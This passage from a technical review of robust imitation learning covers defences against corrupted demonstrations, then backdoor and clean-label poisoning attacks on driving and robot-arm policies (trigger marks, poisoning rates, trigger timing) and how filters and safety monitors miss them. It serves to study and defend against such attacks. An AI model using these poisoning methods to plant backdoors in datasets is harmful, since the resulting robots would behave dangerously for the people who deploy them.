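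Because π′ enters with a minus sign, raising the difference means lowering the penalty of π′. Both networks therefore do ordinary behaviour cloning on whichever batch the median selects, and if that batch contains a false pair, both learn from it. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut.

Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behaviour Cloning on four simulated bodies in PyBullet, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant. Trained agents supplied 60,000 state-action pairs per task, and the share of corrupted pairs ranged from 0 to 20%. On corrupted data, the method scored nearly as well as ordinary behaviour cloning did on clean data. It generally scored better than BCND, and much better than ordinary behaviour cloning on the same corrupted data.

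The corruption in these tests was much milder than the definition allows. Liu and colleagues picked the pairs at random and changed only the actions, although they write that they chose false actions to have the greatest effect and to be hard to detect. They set each control to either a random extreme value, −1 or 1, or a uniformly random value in between. They did not search for critical states, alter what the robot observed or make the false actions agree with one another. The experiments therefore test random noise at a rate of up to 20%, some of it large.

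Even this noise doesn't average out for ordinary behaviour cloning, because the false values replace the correct ones instead of adding to them, and their mean is zero whatever the correct action was. If the right value for a control is 0.6 and 15% of the recordings are false, the average is 0.51, and more data only brings the network closer to that average. This probably explains why ordinary behaviour cloning didn't improve when Liu and colleagues held the corruption at 15% and raised the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Robust Behaviour Cloning did come closer to the expert as the sample grew.

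The tasks were also easy to learn. Ordinary behaviour cloning reached the expert's level with very little clean data, and Liu and colleagues suggest that compounding errors may matter less in these tasks. A running body also repeats the same few movements, so there are few rare states that taking the median could leave out.

The method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as behaviour cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's score, mainly because it has to compute the penalty on every batch before choosing one. For 60,000 pairs, that meant at most ten minutes on half a graphics card.

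Liu and colleagues criticise BCND for tending to strengthen common errors and for discounting correct examples that the policy fits badly. The second criticism also applies to their own method. A correct but unfamiliar pair has a high penalty, which tends to move its batch away from the median, so the network learns less from that pair.

Still, the method should work against some errors that defeat other filters. An adversary who replaced 10% of the actions throughout the dataset with the same wrong value would create a very consistent group of false pairs, but could affect at most 30% of the batches. Agreement among false pairs doesn't increase the number of batches they can affect. The adversary gains more by concentrating the false pairs in a few states.

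### Divide and Repair

If someone has altered only the landing in a recorded flight, the approach before it may still be good training data. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) presents a method that tries to keep such unaltered parts. The method compares the other recordings with a trusted set, which a person has to choose.

This defence cuts every recording into two or three parts of equal length and compares each part with the corresponding part of trusted recordings, using two measures. The *occupancy measure* reflects how often the policy learned from trusted data would visit the same state-action pairs. The *Fréchet distance* measures how far apart two paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back, it is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end.

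The two measures partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. A good flight that runs just beside a trusted one may share no exact states with it, which gives an occupancy measure of zero, but the Fréchet distance will be small. A classifier accepts or rejects the part based on both numbers.

A good but unusual manoeuvre would fail both comparisons. The method therefore accepts a rejected part after all if it earned nearly as much reward as the trusted version. This requires a reward function, and people often use imitation learning to avoid writing one.

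The learner then trains a separate policy for each part of the task, using the trusted data and any parts that passed. While acting, it switches to the next policy when it reaches a state near where the current part usually ends. Policies with their own starting and stopping conditions are called *options*.

Dasgupta justifies the splitting on the grounds that a policy that does worse over the whole task must do worse in at least one part. Another theorem shows that a worse policy must produce different trajectories, but its proof sets the detection threshold at zero, so any difference counts. A practical threshold has to allow for variation among honest demonstrations, and the difference made by one fatal action might then fall below it.

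### Attacks on a lunar landing

Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, the spacecraft game from earlier sections, using 1,000 recordings of a trained agent. The attacks altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the recordings and, in each altered recording, 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions.

The *directed* attack altered consecutive actions, starting at the beginning, middle or end of the flight. It replaced each action with the one that would take the craft furthest from where the original led. The *gradient-based* attack spread its changes out, swapping entries between the moments when the reward was most and least sensitive to the craft's observations. It required knowledge of the learner's reward function.

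The table shows some of the median rewards when the method cut each recording in half. Clean data gives a reward of about 270.

| Attack | Recordings altered | Actions altered in each | Reward before repair | Halves kept | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, beginning | 30% | 90% | 275 | both | 275 |
| Directed, beginning | 60% | 30% | −228 | neither | 269 |
| Directed, end | 60% | 60% | −17 | first | 270 |
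| Directed, end | 90% | 90% | −528 | neither | 269 |
| Gradient-based | 90% | 30% | 131 | second | 261 |
| Gradient-based | 90% | 90% | −338 | neither | 269 |

The first two rows fit the counting argument from the blind corner. The attacker did no harm by altering 27% of all actions in the first case, but the craft crashed in the second after only 18% were altered. The outcomes differed because 30% of the recordings were wrong at the start of the flight in the first case and 60% in the second, so wrong actions were the majority there only in the second.

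The rewards after repair look impressive, but most of the credit probably belongs to the trusted recordings. Dasgupta lists 27 attacks against recordings cut in half:

- In 9, only 30% of the recordings were altered. The method kept everything, and the reward was already close to normal.
- In 12, it rejected both halves. The reward afterwards was exactly 268.76 every time, which suggests that the learner fell back on the same trusted data.
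- In 6, it kept one half and rejected the other. The rewards afterwards ranged from 261 to 277, with an average of 270.

Only the last group tests the idea of saving good parts, and there it gained less than two points on average over what appears to be the trusted data alone. The gain was larger when Dasgupta cut the recordings into thirds. In two gradient-based attacks, the method kept one third and earned rewards of 271 and 276, compared with 255.52 when it rejected everything. Saving good parts might help more with fewer trusted recordings, but these experiments don't vary their number.

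The classifier also had an advantage that a real defender wouldn't, because Dasgupta trained it on 400 recordings that included the same kinds of attack, at the same strengths, as the tests. Its accuracy was 75% on whole recordings, 69% on halves and 71% on thirds. It accepted fewer than 10% of altered recordings, so most of its mistakes must have been rejecting good data. Without the reward check, it would have rejected at least the first half in all nine of the mildest attacks on halves. Dasgupta attributes this to the random starting positions, which make even good flights differ at first.

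None of the attacks were subtle, since the recordings averaged about 250 steps and even the weakest attack altered about 75 actions in each recording it touched. A saboteur who changes one action at a critical moment would barely change either measure. Dasgupta gives this danger as a reason for combining several checks, but the tests don't include such an attack. A backdoor, which the next section describes, could also leave the path and its reward looking normal.

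### When the attacker adapts

Dasgupta expects a capable attacker to notice when an attack fails and design another that gets past the classifier. The paper proposes modelling this contest as a game, for example a Bayesian game, in which each player has incomplete information about the other.

Suppose one check catches long runs of altered actions, another catches scattered changes, and the learner can run only one check on each delivery of data. If the learner always uses the first, the attacker will scatter the changes and never get caught. If it picks between them at random with equal probability, it catches half the attacks of either kind. If scattered changes do more damage when missed, the learner should use the second check more often.

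To calculate the best mixture, the defender must know what attacks are possible, how much harm each would do and how well each check detects them. An attack that nobody thought to include gets past every mixture. Dasgupta proposes the game as future work and reports no experiments with it.

### Malicious demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning

Alipanah points out that most research on robust inverse reinforcement learning deals with disturbances after training and assumes that the demonstrations are reliable. A defence would have to withstand attacks like Alipanah's on the maximum entropy method, introduced in the previous section.

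The attacker describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state at each step. The true reward and the average features are then weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the most harmful policy becomes a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. One set of constraints ensures that an agent could produce these frequencies in the environment. Another keeps the policy's average features within a distance d of the expert's.

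The same constraint limits the damage. Combined with the earlier formula for the loss, δ(V_E − V_A), it gives an upper bound of

δ · d · ‖w‖,

where δ is the share of malicious demonstrations and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of reward weights. Halving the distance therefore halves this limit, whatever the attacker does within it.

Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, report that the average return fell by about 10 points, the penalty for one step off the cliff in CliffWorld, when 10% of 1,000 demonstrations were malicious. The damage was much smaller when the attacker had to imitate the expert's features closely, even at high values of δ. In the CliffWorld tests, the harm from random demonstrations levelled off as d increased, while the harm from malicious ones kept growing.

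A defender could use this by comparing each contributor's average features with those of a trusted expert and rejecting anyone whose averages differ too much. Like Dasgupta's method, this requires trusted recordings. It also requires features that capture what matters for safety, and it works less well when a rare event carries a large penalty. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000 points instead of 10, one extra fall per 100 runs lowers the average reward as much as one extra fall per run would at 10 points, but raises the average number of falls by only 0.01.

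Alipanah's attacker knows the true reward, the environment's dynamics and the expert's demonstrations. Someone who uploads a few recordings to a shared dataset may know none of these exactly. The results therefore describe a worst case for small, discrete environments. The optimisation requires too much computation when there are many states.

As one possible defence, Alipanah suggests inferring several reward functions from different subsets of the demonstrations and acting on their consensus. The arithmetic is the same as for median-of-means. If 100 of 1,000 demonstrations are malicious, splitting the full set into 250 separate groups of four leaves at least 150 groups with no malicious demonstrations. But four demonstrations may be too few to infer a useful reward, and if only a handful of the 1,000 show how to handle a rare danger, nearly all the groups will have no example of it.

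## Poisoned datasets that leave normal performance intact

The defences described so far look for recorded actions that are wrong or at least unusual. But in clean-label poisoning, an attacker leaves every action unchanged and edits only the camera images. The purpose is usually to plant a backdoor, so that the trained policy behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its view.

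Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, ran what they believe is the first study of such attacks on behaviour cloning. They used Car Racing, a game in which the policy sees a small colour image of the track and can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. A trained agent supplied the demonstrations.

### A car that accelerates on cue

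The attacker in this study can edit the dataset but can't influence training or look inside the finished policy. Once the policy is driving, the attacker can read the probabilities it gives each action and add the trigger to the camera image a limited number of times. The attacker wants to make the car accelerate when it shouldn't, for example at a red light.

Kalra and colleagues put a small coloured mark on 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator was accelerating. Those frames made up 2.31% of the dataset. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

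| Training data | Reward in ordinary driving | Share of marked frames in which the policy accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 841.28 | 30.80% |
| 2.31% of frames marked | 838.99 | 96.45% |

The mark gave the attacker almost complete control over one action. The difference in reward was about what we would expect from chance, so a developer who tested the policy on ordinary drives would see nothing wrong.

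Marking too many frames exposes the attack by lowering the policy's reward. The reward stayed roughly level until the attacker had marked 70% to 80% of the accelerating frames, and it collapsed when all of them were marked. Kalra and colleagues suggest that extreme poisoning makes training unstable. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that the policy has no examples of accelerating without the mark, so it learns not to accelerate on an ordinary track.

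The study covers one game and one small network. The attacker inserts the mark into the video feed instead of placing an object beside the road, though some of the robot experiments below used physical objects.

### When the trigger appears

Kalra and colleagues then let the attacker use the trigger 100 times per drive. They compared using it at random moments with using it only when the policy assigned nearly all its probability to actions other than accelerating.

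They measured certainty by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. On a straight road, accelerating and doing nothing may both be fine, and a policy that gives each a probability of 50% has an entropy of 0.69. On a sharp left-hand bend only one action will do. If the policy gives it 99%, the entropy is about 0.07. Low entropy therefore suggests that a wrong action would be costly. (The paper's conclusion describes the chosen moments as states of high uncertainty, but the method selects the opposite.)

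The table shows the average reward over 100 drives for two policies, each trained on data with a different kind of mark.

| Mark | No trigger | Random moments | Critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 832.74 | 794.96 | −4,731.69 |
| Noise-like pattern | 858.38 | 841.96 | 577.43 |

Showing the solid mark at random moments lowered the reward by less than 5%. The demonstrator accelerated in about 46% of frames, so many of these triggers probably made the car accelerate when it would have done so anyway. A brief burst of speed is also easy to correct on a straight road. On a bend, the same burst can take the car off the track and into states that the recordings don't cover, where errors compound.

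The average of −4,731.69 has a standard error of 1,178.56, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11,800 between drives. Some drives must have scored far below the average, so a typical drive may have scored much better. The result for the noise-like pattern varies less and shows a loss of about a third.

Timing also matters when testing a policy, because a tester who knew the trigger but showed it at random moments would conclude that the backdoor was nearly harmless.

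### What a filter sees

In the blind-corner example, all 50 recordings correctly show the driver braking. A clean-label attacker leaves those recordings unchanged and adds the trigger to frames from open road, where the driver was right to accelerate. When the trigger later appears at the corner, the policy accelerates despite its 50 correct examples of braking there.

This dataset contains no wrong actions for a filter to find, because every recorded action is the expert's own. The labels also pass the check against the car's motion, since the car did accelerate. The taxi method would have no basis for marking these actions as unreliable, and VILD would have no basis for raising its estimate of the driver's noise. RIL-Co's assumption that most of the data is correct holds, since all the actions are correct.

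Some methods would favour the marked frames. Suppose a policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.8 on an ordinary stretch of road and 0.99 when the mark is present. The penalties are 0.22 and 0.01, so a filter that drops the worst-fitting pairs would drop the marked ones last. BCND, which weights each pair by the probability of its action, would give the marked frame about 24% more weight than the ordinary one. Median-of-means doesn't help either, because a batch containing marked frames has an ordinary penalty.

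Inspecting the images is more promising. Kalra and colleagues note that a human reviewer or a simple colour check could easily spot the solid mark. But the mark covered only about a thousandth of the image, so a filter that measures the distance between whole frames might miss it. The noise-like pattern is harder to notice, and it still made the policy accelerate in 80.35% of marked frames.

### Why the policy learns the link

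The driver accelerated in 46% of all frames but in 100% of the marked ones. The mark therefore predicts the action, and a network can lower its behaviour-cloning penalty by using it. If the same number of marks had landed on random frames, the driver would have been accelerating in about 46% of those too, and the mark would not have helped predict the action.

Random marks would almost never be as strongly linked to acceleration as the attacker's are. If 231 frames in a 10,000-frame dataset (2.31%) were marked at random, the probability that all of them were accelerating frames would be about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

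The mark's consistency from frame to frame matters more than its appearance. Kalra and colleagues generated the noise-like pattern's random pixel values once and used the same pattern throughout. They expected a pattern regenerated for every frame to be much less likely to create a backdoor.

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) contains a more direct comparison. It tests a way for owners to publish robot demonstrations that nobody can usefully train on, by changing the images slightly and leaving the actions alone. The learner was SmolVLA, a small model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. With the same limit on how far any pixel could change, the results on one set of simulated tasks were:

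| Change to the images | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| Random noise | 73.8% |
| Noise linked to the recorded action | 0.0% |

The random noise disrupted an already trained policy more than the linked noise did, raising its prediction error by 66% compared with 3.8%. But only the linked noise could help a learner predict actions. The policy trained on it had an error of 0.015 on altered frames and 0.84 on clean ones, so it had apparently learned to rely on the noise instead of the scene.

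This is one of the most closely matched comparisons of random and aimed corruption in the literature, because both use the same pixel limit and leave all the actions correct. However, each result comes from a single training run. The random-noise figure also looks unstable, because in another test with half the pixel limit, random noise left only 56.3% success on the same tasks, though that is still far above zero.

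Such a link can arise by accident. If the camera can see a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes, a policy may learn to brake when the lamp is on and then fail to brake in a car without one.

### Guarantees and test drives

The edits in Car Racing are well within the amount of corruption Liu and colleagues allow, but their guarantee covers only the average error over the states the expert visits. The expert never saw the trigger, which the attacker added to some of the recorded frames afterwards, so triggered states have no weight in that average. A policy could match the expert in every ordinary state, with an average error of zero, and still accelerate whenever the trigger appears.

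The guarantee from Foster and colleagues has the same gap, because it compares the learner with the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations were made. Ordinary test drives also have this gap, however many are run, because driving well without the trigger doesn't show how the policy will drive when the trigger appears.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about the structure of the training data. For example, the brake lights of the car ahead are a small red patch that predicts braking, and a driving policy should learn that link. Statistics alone can't distinguish the brake lights from a red patch that an attacker added to the demonstrations to trigger braking.

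Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor corresponds to the strongest feature in the data, and derive a detection method with guarantees. That assumption may hold for a mark that controls the policy almost every time, but an attacker who accepts a weaker link between the mark and the policy's behavior might escape detection.

### Robots that follow instructions

Developers usually start with a vision-language-action model that someone else has trained, such as SmolVLA, and adapt it with demonstrations of their own task. An attacker can therefore tamper with either the model or the demonstrations.

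Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker. When a particular object is in the scene, the robot picks it up and puts it on a plate, whatever the instruction was. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations used to train the OpenVLA-OFT model on a group of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With the object present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs. Without it, the robot completed its instructed tasks in 95.2% of runs, compared with a published figure of 97.6% for a model trained on clean data.

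Under two earlier attacks at the same poisoning rate, the robot completed the attacker's target task in only 7.6% and 14.8% of runs, but it failed its instructed task in 93.6% and 87.4%. Disrupting a robot is therefore much easier than controlling it.

These poisoned demonstrations aren't clean-label, because the recorded actions don't match the instruction. A reviewer who watched the video and read the instruction could see the mismatch. Filters for wrong actions could therefore in principle detect these demonstrations, but each one shows a competent performance of the wrong task, like the deliberate failures that BED sometimes missed.

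The attacker also has much more power than in Car Racing. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker can access the model's internals and control its training, which few people who upload data to a shared collection could do. Their attack still reached 68.8% with ordinary training on the mixed data, but it used a trigger they had already optimised against the model. It reached 20.4% with a basic trigger and their special training method.

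One experiment on a real robot arm used 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 and failed its instructed task in 72. It also failed its instructed task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the tasks were hard even without it.

### A few bad recordings

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, gave the attacker no control over training and used a word in the instruction as the trigger. They adapted SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square, using 320 clean demonstrations. In the poisoned demonstrations, they replaced every action with a fixed arm position.

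| Poisoned demonstrations added | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm moved to the fixed position and stayed there. The clean model also did worse when given an unfamiliar word (first row), so the backdoor accounts for only part of the drop from 50%.

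A recording in which the arm holds one position for 15 seconds should be easy to find in an audit, but Bühler and Schutera tested no filter and left dataset auditing to future work. They estimate that poisoning 1% of a community collection of 22,900 demonstrations would take about 230 poisoned demonstrations, but nobody knows whether the attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number. Earlier research on language models found that about 250 poisoned samples were enough across a wide range of model sizes. If robot models behave similarly, adding more clean data would give little protection.

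In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the data and compared two kinds of wrong action: random movements and the exact reverse of the correct movement. The averages below cover five real-world tasks with SmolVLA.

| Poisoned actions | Failure without the trigger | Failure with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
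| Random | 25% | 71% |
| Reversed | 9% | 90% |

Both rows have the same poisoning rate, but the random actions did more harm than the reversed actions in normal use and less when the trigger appeared. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model treats the random movements as outliers and has trouble learning a consistent pattern from them. With the random actions, the robot failed a quarter of its tasks in normal use, which a developer would notice. The reversed actions are more dangerous, but testing is less likely to reveal them because they left the failure rate close to the 9% of a model trained on clean data.

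### Defences after training

Huang and colleagues tested defences that a developer could apply to a finished model or to its camera images. The scores are for the simulated tasks above.

| Defence | Instructed task, no trigger | Attacker's task, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 more training steps on clean data | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 more training steps on clean data | 90.2% | 73.4% |
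| JPEG compression of the images | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Blurring the images | 91.0% | 72.6% |

The attack retained at least 84% of its original success in every case. Some of the reduction probably came from the robot getting worse at handling objects in general, since its success on instructed tasks also fell.

Training on clean data is a weak defense because those data contain no examples of the trigger. The training does not correct the model's response to the trigger, which can persist while everything else improves. Image filters can remove only what is in the image. Guo and colleagues' attack used the position of the arm as its trigger, and it still succeeded 86% of the time when they halved the image quality.

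Safety systems that monitor a robot's movements can also miss a backdoor. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five demonstrations (10% of the data) for two commercial robot arms. When an ordinary workshop object was in view, the arms dropped the item they were lifting in 8 to 10 of 10 trials. Without the object, they succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 trials. Dropping a screw doesn't exceed any limit on speed, force or joint angle, so a monitor that checks those limits would accept it.

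Zhang and colleagues had more success with a defence that looks for suspicious regions in the background of the camera image and removes them before the image reaches the policy. It reduced successful attacks to 1 in 5, compared with 3 or 4 in 5 after further training on clean data. These samples are very small, and the defence assumes that the trigger isn't on the robot or on an object it has to handle.

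Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, built a defence that monitors the model's internal calculations:

1. Record how the model's internal uncertainty varies across the image and between layers during normal operation.
2. Raise an alarm when a new image produces a pattern outside that range.
3. Cover small regions of the image in turn, and find one whose removal brings the pattern back to normal.
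4. Fill in that region from its surroundings and let the robot continue.

If no small region explains the alarm, the system switches to a safe fallback. Fu and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks that had each reduced the robot's success to zero. With the defence, the trigger reduced the robot's success by an average of only 7.0% of its normal level under one attack and 2.2% under the other. The defence raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. JPEG compression and added noise had no effect on either attack.

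The recovery was less complete on a real robot. The trigger had cut success to 1 in 30 on both tasks. The defence raised it to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other, close to the 17 and 28 that the poisoned model achieved without a trigger.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Attention Betrays* that the model's attention looked much the same with and without the trigger in the early layers and shifted to the trigger only in the later ones, which is a reason to look at several layers. The internal representations of triggered image regions were also very close to those of normal regions, which makes them harder to separate by distance alone. Their defence combines evidence from attention and internal representations, then reconstructs the image without the suspicious region.

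Both methods need access to the model's internal states and a supply of clean examples. They look for a trigger that occupies a limited part of the image, so they do not cover triggers such as a word or a starting position. Fu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who know the defence and design the backdoor to avoid it.

### Owners who alter their own data

Some dataset owners want other researchers to compare existing models on their demonstrations without training new ones on them. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* adds faint noise to every image and links that noise to the recorded actions. A policy trained on the altered images depends on the noise and fails without it, unlike a backdoored policy, which fails when its trigger is present. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, training on the altered data instead of the original cut success rates from 74–85% to at most 7%, while an existing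 model's error on the altered data changed by no more than 2%. On a real two-armed robot, success fell from 90% to zero on one task and from 60% to zero on another.

The protection is partial. On two other benchmarks, success fell only to 33.4% and 17.0%, and a user who reduced the number of colours in the images before training raised success back to 30.4% on one group of LIBERO tasks. Guo and colleagues propose a milder use of their backdoor, as a watermark. An owner can put a suspect robot into the trigger position and see whether it responds. In tests, this method identified the right position on the first guess 97.3% of the time. Unlearnable data is riskier, because a developer who unknowingly trains on it may deploy an unreliable robot, and a saboteur could use the same method to ruin someone else's dataset.

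## Cleaning robot datasets in 2025 and 2026

People record many robot datasets by steering an arm remotely, and their errors differ from the noise that researchers add in simulation. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) put a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and asked 40 passers-by, none familiar with robots, to pour a topping onto ice cream. Each had up to three minutes to practise with a game controller, then one attempt.

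Thirty-four of the 40 demonstrations succeeded, in many different ways. After gripping the jar, 14 people shook it slightly to test their hold, and 17 poured out a little topping first to check that the jar was in the right place. One person noticed a bad grip, returned the arm to its starting position and did the whole task again. A perfect demonstration would contain none of these movements, but unlike random noise, they have a purpose, and different people make the same ones at the same difficult moments. Yu and colleagues therefore warn against using injected noise, or the output of half-trained agents, as a stand-in for human error. Most of the tests of VILD, BCND and Robust Behaviour Cloning used injected noise. A filter such as BED might reject the 14 demonstrations in which people shook the jar.

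People's ratings can mislead a curator too. In an online test, viewers watched a robot drop the cup early in a tea-making task. At the last step, the group rating the robot's performance gave it an average of 91 out of 100, while the group rating how much of the task was complete gave an average of 23. In the ice cream study, a final completion score below 90 identified every failed demonstration. The score is therefore an easy way to label failures, though it wouldn't catch a poisoned demonstration that completes its task.

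### Outlier filtering and repair

The method of Chen and colleagues, which repairs suspicious recordings instead of discounting them, works in five steps:

1. Train two autoencoders, one on states and one on actions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.
2. Give each compressed state and action a *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded its surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are.
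3. Treat the half of the states with the lowest factors as clean, and do the same for the actions.
4. Train two diffusion models on the pairs in which both parts passed. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step. One model restores an action given the state, and the other restores a state given the action.
5. Repair the pairs in which one part failed, and discard those in which both failed.

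Suppose a recorded value is on average 0.5 away from its nearest neighbours, while those neighbours are only 0.1 away from theirs. The value's surroundings are about five times sparser than theirs, so its factor is about 5. In a rare but necessary part of a task, such as closing the gripper, all these distances might be 0.5. The factor is then about 1, and the filter keeps the value.

Chen and colleagues assume that noise affects each state and each action independently. At a noise rate of 20%, both parts would be wrong in only 4% of pairs, so most damaged pairs would still have a good part to guide the repair. But the filter flags half of the values regardless of the true noise rate. In one test it discarded 2,638 of 10,000 pairs, although only about 400 would have been noisy in both parts.

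The table shows success rates for three tasks with a robot arm or hand, and scores for Walker, a simulated walking body.

| Task | Noise rate | Behaviour cloning | Filter and repair | BCND (five networks) | Filter and repair (five networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | 20% | 44% | 91% | 53% | 92% |
| FetchPush | 20% | 68% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| HandRotate | 40% | 46% | 52% | 55% | 55% |
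| Walker | 20% | 4,457 | 5,066 | 5,145 | 6,168 |

The gain on FetchPick depended heavily on how much data the filter classed as clean. Success was 54% when it classed 90% of the values as clean and 91% at 50%. Success fell to 33% at 40%, probably because too little data remained to train on.

Chen and colleagues also varied the noise on FetchPick. When they added a constant offset as well as Gaussian noise to the corrupted fifth of the values, behaviour cloning succeeded 9% of the time on the corrupted data and 76% on the repaired data. With uniform noise and no offset, repair didn't help (72% against 75%), because evenly spread errors have neighbours at similar distances. The offset tests suggest that repair can help with consistent errors, but four-fifths of the values were still correct. If a misaligned sensor had shifted every value, the diffusion models would have learned the shifted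 values as normal.

The method also isn't designed to correct demonstrations that accurately record bad behaviour. If someone grips the jar badly, the recorded positions and commands may all be right.

Deliberate edits could even make the repair step corrupt good data. The saboteur's false labels at the blind corner would probably pass the filter. The action model would then learn that accelerating is slightly more likely there, and it might change a correct "brake" label that had been flagged to "accelerate". This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues tested no attacks.

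SMILE, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues, uses diffusion to compare skill. It adds Gaussian noise to actions in steps, so that more steps imitate a less skilled demonstrator. A network estimates how many noise steps separate the current policy from each demonstrator. Every 2,500 training rounds, SMILE drops the demonstrations that seem no better than the policy, so its standard rises as the policy improves. In two of the three simulated tasks that Yuan and colleagues examined in detail, nearly all the demonstrations left at the end came from experts. The method needs continuous actions, because a random change to one of a few discrete actions could turn a bad action into a good one. The tests included only noisy poor demonstrations, so they don't show how SMILE would treat a driver who consistently steers too far right.

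### Influence functions

Whether a demonstration looks unusual is only indirect evidence of whether it does harm. Influence functions estimate the effect itself. Let θ be the policy's parameters after training, ℓ(z; θ) the training penalty on example z, and f(θ) any quantity we care about. If z counted slightly more in training, f would change at the rate

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which moving the parameters makes them fit z worse, so training on z moves them along −∇ℓ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training penalty, and it measures how sharply that penalty rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The gradient ∇f converts the movement of the parameters into a change in f. Dividing I(z) by −n, where n is the number of examples, estimates how f would change if we removed z.

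Suppose nine recordings of a bend give a steering angle of 10 degrees and one gives 20. A model with a single parameter, trained on half the squared error, learns the mean, 11 degrees. Let f be that angle. Then ∇f and H are both 1. For the 20-degree recording, ∇ℓ is 11 − 20 = −9, so I(z) is 9. Without retraining the model, we can estimate that removing this recording changes the angle by −0.9 degrees, which is close to the true change of −1 degree.

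(Neural networks don't satisfy all the assumptions behind the formula, and H is too large to invert directly, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.)

The score depends on the choice of f. If the correct angle is 10 degrees, the outlier recording does harm, but if the correct angle is 20 degrees, it is the only useful recording.

### CUPID: tracing success and failure

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, chose the policy's expected result as f. They run the trained policy a number of times and record each run as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1). The influence of a demonstration d is then the average over runs of

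(R/T) × Σ Σ A((s′,a′), (s,a)),

where T is the number of steps. The sums run over the pairs (s′,a′) in the run and the pairs (s,a) in d. A is the influence of one demonstrated pair on the log-probability of an action the robot took. A demonstration therefore gains credit for making the actions in successful runs more likely and loses credit for doing the same in failed runs. To clean a dataset, CUPID removes the demonstrations with the lowest totals, but the user has to decide how many.

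Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm, with 25 runs per task and datasets of 120 to 160 demonstrations. In the TuckBox task, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin and the rest picked it up. They then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

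In Bookshelf, the robot had to pull a book out sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the data, but sideways pulls appeared more often with a white background. In front of a white background, the original policy often pulled sideways when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that linked white backgrounds to sideways pulls and raised success to 84%.

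Agia and colleagues also tried combining CUPID with a score that penalises demonstrations with erratic influence. This helped on datasets of mixed quality. On a simulated two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected this way, outperformed a published policy. But in TuckBox the method gave lower scores to the pick-up demonstrations, which varied more than the sliding ones, and the resulting policy kept sliding the bin.

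Removing data doesn't always help. In one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while in another, removing almost any of them hurt performance. Calculating the influences takes about as much computation as training the policy, though data chosen with a small policy also improved a much larger one. Later work extends influence-based curation to simulated demonstrations that supplement real ones (*TUCO*, 2026) and to datasets covering many tasks (*ATHENA*, 2026).

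### Quality over Quantity: comparing with trusted examples

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a small validation set of good demonstrations instead of test runs. Let g(s,a) be the gradient of log π(a|s), scaled to length 1. It is the direction in which training on that pair pushes the parameters. The score of a training pair is

max over (s′,a′) in the validation set of g(s′,a′) · g(s,a).

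A score of 1 means some validation pair pushes the parameters in exactly the same direction as the pair being scored. The formula leaves out H to save computation. The method, QoQ, then averages the scores within each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

Lee and colleagues found that taking the maximum gave better results than averaging. Most validation moments have nothing to do with a given training pair, so averaging can hide a strong match. Suppose a training pair shows a good grasp, and its products with validation pairs for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing are 0, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.4. The average is only 0.05, but the maximum is 0.9.

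QoQ was tested on datasets that mixed successful and failed demonstrations, with ten successful demonstrations for validation. Curation accuracy is the share of retained data that comes from successful demonstrations.

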